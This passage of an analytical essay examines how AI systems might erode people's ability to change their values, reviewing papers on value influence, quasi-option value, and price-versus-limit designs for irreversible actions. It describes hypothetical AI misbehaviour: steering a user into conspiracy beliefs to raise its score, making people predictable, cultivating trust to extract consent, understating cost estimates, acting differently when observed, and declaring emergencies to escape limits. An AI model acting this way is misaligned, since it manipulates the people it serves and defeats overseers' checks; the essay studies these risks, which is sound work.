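So far, every possible goal has had equal weight, however unlikely anyone is to hold it. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could instead weight goals by a changing estimate of what people want. This would be a compromise between their method and an assistance game, but it would again give unlikely views little protection.

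The severity of the problem depends on whose estimate the AI uses. Suppose ten parents can each choose a majority-language or a minority-language school for their child. Nine now prefer the majority-language school, and one prefers the other. The AI closes the minority-language school. Let x = 1, and scale the two weights so that they add to 2, which gives every parent 1 bit before the closure. The losses, in bits, are as follows.

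| Weights on the two goals | Loss to each of the nine | Loss to the dissenter | Fall in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% on the majority-language school for everyone | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 90% on the school that each parent now prefers | 0.15 | 3.32 | 1 |

A shared estimate nearly erases the dissenter's loss, because it treats the dissenter as an average parent. With individual estimates, P falls by the full amount, because closing the school leaves the dissenter with very little power. But the AI must then know what each person values, a requirement Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid. Individual estimates also protect only people who already dissent. If all ten parents now preferred the majority-language school, closing the other one would lower P by only 0.15, even if some of them would later have changed their minds.

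## How could one measure the loss of people's ability to change their values?

People can lose the ability to change their values in three ways. They can lose the means to live by a new value, such as schools that teach a language. They can lose a way to adopt it, such as a vote that could change the law. Or they can lose the conditions that would lead them to hold it, such as contact with people who already do.

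Suppose an AI administers a region's carer's allowance, which goes only to people who look after a relative. Without the AI's influence, 30% of residents would come to think over ten years that people who look after a friend should also get the allowance. A majority of the 25-member council can change the rule. The table shows an example of each loss.

| What happens | Policies within reach | Votes needed | Residents who come to hold the new view |
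|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 2 | 13 | 30% |
| Means: the council closes its payments office, and the AI's system can pay only relatives | 1 | 13 | 30% |
| Route: the AI supplier's contract requires a two-thirds vote for any change | 2 | 17 | 30% |
| Formation: residents ask AI assistants about care, and the answers mention only relatives | 2 | 13 | 5% |

A count of reachable states, such as relative reachability, detects only the loss of means. V_L, the value with learning, can rise when people lose the conditions for forming a new view. Suppose the present rule is worth 10 by present values and 4 by the new ones, and the wider rule is worth 8 by the new values. If the new view has a 30% chance of prevailing, V_L is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. V_L rises to 10 if the AI stops the view from spreading.

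The formula takes the probability of each future value as given. A designer could instead use the probabilities that would have held without the AI, as in Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual method, but would then have to find out how much the AI changes what people come to value.

### Why an AI could gain from predictable values

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes this question precise. It considers all the sequences of values a person might go through, and how probable each would be if the AI did nothing. The AI influences the person's values if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for the AI to do this if every policy that maximises the objective influences the person's values.

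In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Showing them is worth −100 by his original values and 100 by a believer's. If the developer scores each step by the values Bob holds at the time, the AI loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later step. Over three or more steps, its best policy is to convert him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, because the clicks come from users whose tastes the system has already shaped.

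Scoring by Bob's initial values avoids this conversion but can lock in whatever he believed at the start. If he was already a believer when the developer learned his values, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses the belief, it will convert him again. Relearning his values from time to time may not help, because he may ask to remain a believer.

The developer also cannot rely on a short planning horizon. An AI that plans only one step ahead cannot carry out a long campaign of persuasion, but it may still choose clickbait, which raises engagement now and loses the user's trust later.

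An AI can improve its score by making people more predictable, because predictable values are easier to serve. Suppose an assistant scores 1 point each year it correctly guesses which of two benefit rules a resident prefers, and it always guesses the one they preferred last year. If residents keep their view each year with probability 0.8, the assistant averages 0.8. If discouraging them from reconsidering raises that probability to 0.95, it averages 0.95 without understanding them any better. This example shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects the assistants people use now.

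### How an assistant can slow a change of values

An assistant can also hold people back without any incentive to do so. In July 2026, Google DeepMind researchers modelled this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each person in the model has a personal assistant. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's model of those values, and E for the values that would best fit current conditions. All three are points in a space with many dimensions. At each step they change as follows:

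M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)] + social influence + random exploration.

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns about the person, and w is how fast the person learns from conditions. M is a running average of the person's past values, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person back towards that average. The paper calls α "alignment strength", on the view that people trust a closely aligned assistant more and so let it influence them more.

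To find the lag, leave out social influence and exploration, and let conditions move at a constant speed v. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, each some distance behind. M moves at λ(V − M), so

V − M = v/λ.

V moves at w(E − V) − α(V − M), which must also equal v. Substituting v/λ for V − M gives

E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w.

Dividing by v gives the lag in time, (1 + α/λ)/w steps. With the paper's default settings of w = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, people's values lag 40 steps behind conditions, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. The last column of the next table gives the solution to the same equations for a sudden change in conditions.

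| Pull α | Assistant's learning rate λ | Lag behind steady change, in steps | Steps to close 90% of the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 287 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 93 |

A developer who checked only how well the assistant matched its users would miss the lag, because V − M does not depend on α. With a drift of 0.002 per step, V − M is 0.02 however hard the assistant pulls. In the model, people stop using an assistant that misrepresents them, but with a gap of 0.02 they still use it 99.8% of the time, a situation the paper calls a trust trap.

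The paper proves that a stronger pull always makes people worse off when conditions drift steadily. With the default drift, the harm is small unless the pull is strong. Welfare, which is 1 for a perfect fit with conditions, is about 0.99 with no pull, 0.98 with α = 0.1 and 0.87 with α = 0.5.

The simulations, with 1,000 people and 60 dimensions of value, follow the same pattern. After a sudden change, recovery takes much longer when α is above 0.25 and λ is below 0.1. One run with α = 0.5 ends 120 steps after the change, when 37% of the gap would still remain under the equations above, so the population may seem trapped in outdated values only because the run is short. The paper also proves that the effects of any single shock eventually fade, so "lock-in" in the basic model means a delayed recovery.

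People can still lose an option permanently because of a delay if something else removes it in the meantime. Suppose a minority-language school will close for good 100 steps after conditions begin to favour it. With no pull, people's values cover 90% of the gap in 46 steps, leaving time to save the school. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, they have covered only 57% of the gap when the school closes.

Some extensions of the model have lasting effects. Suppose two communities have no contact, and the best-fitting values are +1 for one and −1 for the other. If a developer also pulls every assistant's model towards a fixed set of values at 0, as strongly as the assistant learns from its user, the communities' values settle at +0.5 and −0.5 under the default settings and stay there as long as the pull continues.

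In another extension, the assistant also filters what people learn about the world. If half of what they take to be current conditions is the assistant's record of their past values, the default lag rises from 40 steps to 90. This resembles the case of the carer's allowance, in which the answers mention only relatives.

Conditions may also depend on people's values, because people make their own institutions. Let κ be the rate at which institutions move towards the population's average values. Conditions then change at the speed

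v/(1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

With κ = 0.05, society moves at half its original speed if the assistant has no pull, a third with the default pull and a seventh with α = 0.5. At the default pull, the distance between people's values and conditions is a third of what it was when conditions moved independently. Anyone who measured only that distance would see an improvement, even though society had slowed down.

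All these results assume that some values fit the conditions best and that people do better by moving towards them. The paper acknowledges that conditions can also change in a harmful direction, for example by eroding human rights, and that a pull towards past values could then protect people. The model gives everyone an assistant with the same settings and has no births or deaths. Its parameters are not estimated from data, and a step does not represent a fixed length of time, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

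The paper suggests weakening the assistant's pull on people's values whenever those values are far from E, the values that fit current conditions. In a simulation, this let people adapt sooner, but the assistant also had to learn faster, or it later pulled them back toward its outdated model. The remedy requires some signal of what E is, and if the AI supplies that signal, it decides when people ought to change.

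### Evidence from chatbot use

The largest test of whether chatbots narrow people's ideas gave mixed results. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn again from the people they have influenced.

In the paper's mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and the AI's view. They treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it already reflects their own views, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose the AI gives weight a to each of n people, and each person gives weight h to the AI. If n × a × h is above 1, the group becomes confident in a false answer. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just over 0.1, although people may give less weight to an opinion that comes from a larger group.

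Qiu and colleagues then analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over a year. They set aside 97,809 conversations that mostly looked like automated use. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree by similarity, and concentrated on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure draws two concepts at random from people's messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both:

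D = 1 − log(E[T/C]) / log T,

where T is the number of concepts in the tree and C is the number in that cluster. D is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if they are unrelated.

Over the year, D fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, however, four of the five other measures showed no significant change.

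A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for time, language and other factors. Each additional switch was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two (p = 0.035 and 0.030). On the main measure, p was 0.07. The differences were small. Measured in standard deviations of the variation that the controls left unexplained, diversity was about 0.11 lower per switch on these three measures and less than 0.05 lower on the other three. Neither of the two significant results would remain so after a standard correction for running six tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.008.

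Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and say they do not know why diversity fell after the switches. People may have used the newer versions for different tasks. Even if people raise fewer topics with a chatbot, their range of values may not be narrower. The models in the data are old, and newer assistants that remember their users could have stronger or weaker effects.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 GPT-4.1 Nano agents repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the agents' own views. On each of four political and social questions, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. People may respond to such a loop differently from language models.

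Other studies show that AI can change opinions in more than one direction. The DeepMind paper cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. It also cites Costello and colleagues, who found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Here the AI helped people revise a belief they had held firmly. A 2025 survey of 15,000 people in five countries, by Zhang and colleagues, found that people's preferences varied much more than language models' responses. That is a reason to expect people's preferences to narrow, but it doesn't show that they have.

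### What a council could measure

The cost of changing a rule is the easiest indicator to define. Jones and Ostroy's *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (1984) relates the value of flexibility to how much information a decision-maker expects to receive. In Graham-Tomasi's statement of their definition, G(x, s, k) is the set of positions someone can reach from x at a cost of at most k when the state of the world is s. Position x is more flexible than x′ if G(x, s, k) contains everything in G(x′, s, k) for every s and k.

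The definition often leaves two positions unranked. Suppose the council, using its own staff, could extend the carer's allowance to friends for £0.2 million or replace it with a payment to every adult for £3 million. With the AI, the first change would cost £1 million and the second £2 million. A council with £0.5 million to spend has more options with its own staff, while one with £2 million has more with the AI. To choose between its staff and the AI, the council must judge which changes residents are likely to want and how much it could spend.

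The council could use its past rule changes to estimate what a new one would require, including the time from decision to first payment. It could also rehearse a change on a test copy of the system. If the AI supplies the estimates, it can understate them, or it can make changes easy only while it cooperates. The council should therefore measure what a change would require if the AI didn't help. This would show whether people had lost the means to make a change, but not whether anyone could get it approved.

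For that, the council needs to know how much support a change requires and who can block it, which it can find in its own procedures and the supplier's contract. If each of the 25 members independently has an even chance of supporting the wider allowance, it has a 50% chance of passing by simple majority. If the contract requires 17 votes, the chance falls to 5.4%. Real councillors influence one another, so these aren't forecasts, but they show how much requiring a few more votes can matter.

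An AI could obstruct a change without touching the voting rule, for example by leaving the issue out of the briefings it writes for councillors. It could also influence the people whose approval it needs. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes an assistant that must ask for consent before important actions. It builds its users' trust because trusting users are easier to assist, and they then approve things they would once have refused. The record would show that the assistant had obtained consent every time. The council should therefore also track how many of the residents' own proposals reach a vote.

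A lower voting threshold is not always better. If 13 votes can extend the allowance to friends, 13 votes may also be enough to take it away from an unpopular minority. The council should record separately how many votes each change needs.

The diversity of residents' values is harder to interpret. The council could ask the same questions every year and calculate the entropy of the answers, which is highest when opinion is evenly split. If 30% of residents favour including friends, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If only 5% do, it is 0.29 bits. But two equal camps whose members never change their minds would score the maximum of 1 bit. An AI could produce that result by telling the people in each camp what they want to hear. Diversity can also fall because people have found good reasons to agree. A fall is worth investigating, but an AI rewarded for diversity would have a reason to keep people divided.

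The most direct way to test whether people can still form new values is to compare people who use the AI with similar people who do not. The council could randomly choose which residents get an assistant and ask both groups about the allowance each year. Suppose that among residents who have cared for a friend, 20% of those without an assistant come to favour the wider rule, compared with 8% of those with one. The assistant would then have reduced the change by 12 percentage points. The council would still have to find out whether it did so by giving residents good reasons or by keeping the issue from their attention.

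Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run such experiments on a large scale, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies. But an AI that recognised the participants could behave better towards them than towards everyone else. The comparison also becomes less informative as AI use spreads, because people without an assistant will pick up views from people who have one.

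These indicators cover only the changes that someone has thought to ask about. Chávez and Shachter give the example of a plan for carrying missionaries across a river, which allows for a broken oar and a sudden storm but fails when the boat leaks. They suggest testing a plan against the uncertainties people can list, for clues to how it would cope with the rest. The council could do this by rehearsing changes that residents propose and the AI has not seen in advance. An AI that had prepared only for the expected changes would then do badly.

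## Would a rule on irreversible actions work better than a price on them?

A designer can set an AI's penalty for destroying an option only if someone can quantify the loss. Environmental economists have tried to estimate quasi-option value (QOV) since the 1980s but have produced few figures.

### Attempts to measure QOV

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) worked through what they call a partly hypothetical example. In 1977 a search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year. Plant breeders might use it to produce a perennial crop, but only if nobody had cleared its habitat first. Fisher and Hanemann asked what it was worth in 1976 to leave the land alone and learn more.

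They took supply and demand curves for American corn from earlier research and assumed that a new variety would make corn cheaper by an unknown amount. They gave preserving the habitat a 25% chance of bringing a benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and developing the land a 90% chance, up to $7 billion. The expected later benefits were $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would plan to develop. A planner who would learn both actual benefits before choosing could expect $0.328 billion more, which is the quasi-option value. That planner should therefore clear the land at once only if doing so brings an immediate gain of more than $0.328 billion.

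The corn curves came from data, but the probabilities were assumptions, and QOV depends heavily on them. With everything else the same, QOV would be about $0.10 billion if the habitat's chance of bringing a benefit were 5% instead of 25%, and about $0.62 billion if it were 50%. Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating", because they knew the plant existed. A planner would normally have to survey the area and guess.

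They also suggest asking the planner directly how much he or she would pay for information that will arrive before the later choice, or would need to be paid to go without it. The two answers agree if money is a perfect substitute for information, but otherwise they can differ. The gap could be wide for a value-change option. For example, a poor community might be able to pay very little to keep its minority-language school but refuse any sum to give it up.

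Surveys have found that people value the chance to learn. The most relevant case in the OECD's chapter is a 2010 study by Strazzera and colleagues of a wetland in Sardinia. Residents were willing to pay significantly more for cautious plans when they heard that there was more to learn about the wetland's scientific and cultural value. But the amount residents would pay for caution may differ from what the information would be worth to a planner.

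Climate policy is even harder, because money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and the warming that results from not cutting them may be irreversible. According to the OECD's chapter, nobody has reliable probabilities for the worst outcomes. Ulph and Ulph's results showed that even the sign of the adjustment for learning is open to dispute.

An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the option value of conservation is "nearly impossible today to calculate". It recommends hedging instead, with refuges above a minimum size, routes for animals to move between them, and a varied portfolio of protected species. A government can set all of these without first estimating a price.

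### The safe minimum standard

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a rule of this kind in 1952. A species or a soil often has a critical zone, a level of decline from which people cannot restore it at any reasonable cost. His "safe minimum standard" was to stay out of that zone. In 1978, Richard Bishop restated the rule for endangered species, saying that society should preserve them unless the cost is unacceptably high. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires defenders of a species to show that it is worth more than the project that threatens it. Bishop's rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that saving the species would cost too much. The political process decides what cost is unacceptable.

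Bishop, following Ciriacy-Wantrup, had defended the rule as a way to minimise the worst possible loss. Richard Ready and Bishop showed in 1991 that this defence fails. Suppose preserving a wild plant costs 10, and a crop disease may strike and cause a loss of 100 unless breeders have the plant. The worst result is a loss of 10 with preservation and 100 without it, so the planner should preserve the plant. Now suppose the disease has already struck, and the plant may or may not hold the cure. The worst result is a loss of 110 with preservation and 100 without it, so the planner should let the plant die out, however cheap it is to save.

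A planner who minimises the greatest possible regret would preserve the plant in both cases, since the greatest regret is 10 with preservation and 90 without it. But this criterion ignores probabilities, so the planner would preserve the plant even if the chance of a cure were one in a million. The safe minimum standard is easier to defend as a commitment to later generations, with a limit on what the present generation must give up for it.

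Cass Sunstein's precautionary principle for irreversible harm, set out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), is closer to a price than a rule, despite its name. Sunstein had criticised stronger versions of the precautionary principle for forbidding inaction as well as action, since both carry risks. He argued instead that regulators should be willing to pay a premium to keep options open until they know more, much as an investor pays for a financial option. The right premium depends on the same estimates that economists have found hard to make.

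### When a limit is better than a price

Setting a limit requires guessing at the loss, just as setting a price does, so being unable to estimate the loss accurately does not by itself favour a limit. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares a tax on pollution with a cap on it when the regulator must choose before knowing the costs. The same mathematics applies to a designer who must choose between penalising an AI for each option it removes and limiting how many it can remove.

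Let q be the number of options removed, such as schools closed. The gain from removing one more is a + u − cq, where u is a shift that the AI will observe but the designer cannot predict, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The harm from removing one more is m + dq. Under the best limit, the AI removes a fixed number, q*. Under the best price, it removes q* + u/c, because it adjusts to what it observes. The expected advantage of the price over the limit is

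σ²(c − d) / (2c²).

The price is better if c is larger than d, so that the harm rises slowly as options disappear. With c = 1 and σ² = 1, a d of 0.5 favours the price by 0.25, and a d of 3 favours the limit by 1. If a region has ten minority-language schools, closing the first may do little harm to the language, but closing the last may end it. A limit is most useful when only a few schools are left, because the harm from each closure then rises steeply. Ciriacy-Wantrup's critical zone follows the same pattern.

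The designer may also be unsure about m, the basic level of harm. If this uncertainty is unrelated to u, it affects the price and the limit equally, so it doesn't change how they compare. But if the harm tends to be high when the apparent gain is high, the price loses some of its advantage. This could plausibly happen with an AI whose reward is faulty, since the actions with the largest apparent gains may be the ones where the reward is most mistaken.

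*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) makes a related argument for absolute limits. Suppose an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people. It is extremely unlikely that people would want this and much more likely that the AI is misaligned, so a prohibition would usually improve the AI's behaviour. This argument works well for acts that are almost never right, but it is much weaker for closing a school, because elected councils often have good reasons to do that.

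An absolute limit also has to allow for risk, since almost any action has some tiny chance of causing a forbidden outcome. Barrington proposes calculating the expected amount of rule-breaking and rounding it to the nearest multiple of n. The AI first minimises the rounded figure, then uses expected value to choose among tied actions. If ending a language counts as 1 and n is 0.1, a 4% risk of ending one language rounds to zero, so the AI can weigh it against other things. A 6% risk rounds to 0.1, and so does a 1% risk of ending ten languages. The AI must avoid both if it has an alternative that rounds to zero.

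Rounding small risks to zero has an awkward effect on learning, as one of Barrington's own examples shows. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, firing will kill her, but many other people will die if he does not fire. If any other chamber is loaded, firing will only frighten her. Ronnie would not fire if he knew which chamber was loaded, whichever it was. If he doesn't know, he rounds the 1% risk of killing her to zero and fires because he might save lives.

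Ronnie's expected value is higher if he never finds out. Learning can therefore have a negative value under a rounded limit, whereas QOV for an ordinary planner is never negative. Barrington argues that agents with such a limit are not irrational, but an AI under one could have a reason not to investigate whether a closure would end a language. The designer should therefore require it to investigate before any irreversible step.

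### What developers tell their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all combine weights and limits, or have drafted rules that would.

According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added guidance on irreversible actions in September 2025 to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to keep their actions in proportion to the task. A model should make a backup or do a trial run before a step it cannot undo. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. When a user's goals are unclear, it should minimise "expected irreversible costs". This guidance works as a weight, because a model following it must compare the size and probability of a loss with the benefit of the task.

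At that time the guidance had "root" authority, so no developer or user could override it. OpenAI changed this on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the changelog, which makes the control of side effects "a user-level principle", so users can now explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit.

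Letting the user waive the caution is reasonable when the user owns the emails, but much less so when other people bear the loss. For example, an official who wants to close a minority-language school would also be the one entitled to waive the caution. OpenAI has separate red lines against using its models to undermine human autonomy or erode "participation in civic processes". These might protect a community's vote on the school, but they probably wouldn't protect the school itself.

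Other parts of the current Spec work as limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's explanation of harm minimisation covers both firm safety boundaries and the foreseeable consequences of an action. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on human oversight that prohibits models from evading monitoring, correction or shutdown. A model that obeys this section leaves people able to change its value target later.

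Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, clearly separates fixed rules from factors to be weighed. Claude is not supposed to weigh a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, against anything. In most other cases, whether a harm can be reversed is one factor among several, alongside its probability, its severity and the number of people affected. The constitution also advises Claude that the moment before a potentially destructive action is usually the best time to stop and ask a person.

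Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 relies more on ranking. THE Journal reported that the code puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

These documents describe how models are meant to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The 2026 agent tests described earlier are only partial checks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measured authorisation, not irreversibility, and Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard outside the model. Their test shows how well a limit can be enforced, but not whether the model would keep to it without the guard.

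A more direct test would offer an agent a reversible way and a faster, irreversible way to reach the same goal, and vary how much time the irreversible one saves. An agent that weighs irreversibility against time should switch to the irreversible way once it saves enough time, while an agent that treats irreversibility as a limit should never switch.

### Objections to both approaches

Almost every act is irreversible in some respect. A recipient can't unread an email, and OpenAI's 2025 list of side effects included using up the user's time. A literal ban on irreversible actions would therefore forbid almost everything. A price avoids this problem because QOV is zero when nothing people could learn would change what they wanted to do, as with most emails. Supporters of a rule can reply, as Ciriacy-Wantrup did, by specifying what has to survive, such as a breeding population or a certain number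 of schools. The rule then doesn't protect anything missing from the list, but a price has much the same gap, since it covers only the future values that someone has thought to include.

Some options may not be worth preserving. Suppose a country has abolished slavery and wants to make its return legally impossible. If there is a 1% chance that a later majority will want slavery back, and that majority would value its return at 50, an AI that considered only the majority's values would subtract 0.5 from the value of the new law. If the AI also counted the people who would be enslaved, the result would usually reverse, but a large or fanatical enough majority could still outweigh them. A rule that preserved every option would be worse, because it would forbid the law.

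John Stuart Mill suggested the best reply in 1859, when he argued that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell themselves into slavery. An AI could similarly protect an option only if using it would leave other people able to change their own values and rules. Restoring slavery fails this test, while reopening a school or repealing a tax passes. The test does not depend on whether the majority finds a change immoral, which is important because majorities have found many dissenters' causes immoral. It doesn't settle every case, such as the death penalty, which takes away all the options of the person executed but few of anyone else's.

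Both approaches can also favour people who benefit from the status quo. Suppose a region with no minority-language school is considering whether to open one. A rule against irreversible actions would allow it to wait, even though the language's last fluent teachers are retiring. If their retirement cuts the chance of setting up a workable school by 10% a year, a five-year review leaves 59% of the original chance. OpenAI's 2025 Spec had a similar bias, because it required models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflicted.

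A price can correct the bias if the designer also charges for options lost by waiting, and a rule can correct it if the pause it imposes has an expiry date. The AI would pause an irreversible action only until the expected information arrived, and would then need permission to extend the pause. If the pause delayed a new school, for example, the school's opponents should not be able to extend it by themselves, since they would gain from every extension.

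The fourth objection is that the AI's choice depends on how much weight it gives the distant future. Suppose a school preserves an option worth 1 a year to later generations forever. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the option is worth 20 today. At 1% it is worth 100, and at 0.1% it is worth 1,000. If the same money could pay for a clinic worth 50 to people now, the AI would choose the clinic at 5% and the school at 1%. Research into schools or clinics would not settle which rate to use. An absolute limit is more extreme, because it would protect the school however much the clinic was worth.

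One reply is that few options last forever, even if nobody destroys them. If each year there is a 4% chance that the school's option would disappear anyway or be replaced by something else, its total value is its annual value divided by the sum of the discount rate and this 4%. At a discount rate of 1%, the option is then worth 20 instead of 100, and the AI would choose the clinic. Meeting present needs can also preserve people's options to change their values, since a child who dies for lack of a clinic loses every option. The best reply for the limit is Bishop's exception for unacceptable costs. People could also cap the total they are willing to give up each year to preserve options.

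### A limit for grave losses and a price for the rest

An AI could combine the limit and the price by following Barrington's ordering. It would first rule out actions that break the limit, then compare the rest by expected value, which can include a price on lost options. The limit would apply near the critical zone, where a mistake does the most damage, and the price everywhere else.

A safe limit must leave a margin. If the region keeps only one minority-language school, and each school has a 5% chance a year of closing for reasons unrelated to the AI, that school has a 60% chance of still being open in ten years. With two schools, the chance that at least one survives is 84%, and with three it is 94%. These figures assume that closures are independent and that nobody opens a replacement. If the same budget cut could close all three schools, the chance that at least one survives is lower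 than 94%.

Suppose the region requires at least three schools, unless the cost is unacceptable, and charges the AI 1 for each unit of expected loss. This mixed design differs from the two simpler ones as follows.

| Proposal | Saving | Expected loss | Price only | Ban on all closures | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close one of ten schools | 0.3 | 0.1 | Close | Keep | Close |
| Close one of ten, where the loss is greater | 0.3 | 0.5 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
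| Close one of the last three | 0.3 | 0.2 | Close | Keep | Keep |
| Close one of the last three to pay for emergency care | 50 | 0.2 | Close | Keep | People decide |

In the third row, the mixed design gives up an apparent gain of 0.1. This small sacrifice protects against a bad forecast, since the expected loss of 0.2 depends on the AI's estimate of how likely the dissenters' view is to prevail. If the true loss were 0.5, closing the school would be an irreversible mistake.

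The last row requires people to decide because the AI could otherwise escape the limit by declaring an emergency. Those people should include the families who use the school, because a majority deciding alone could set the threshold for an unacceptable cost so low that the limit never applied.
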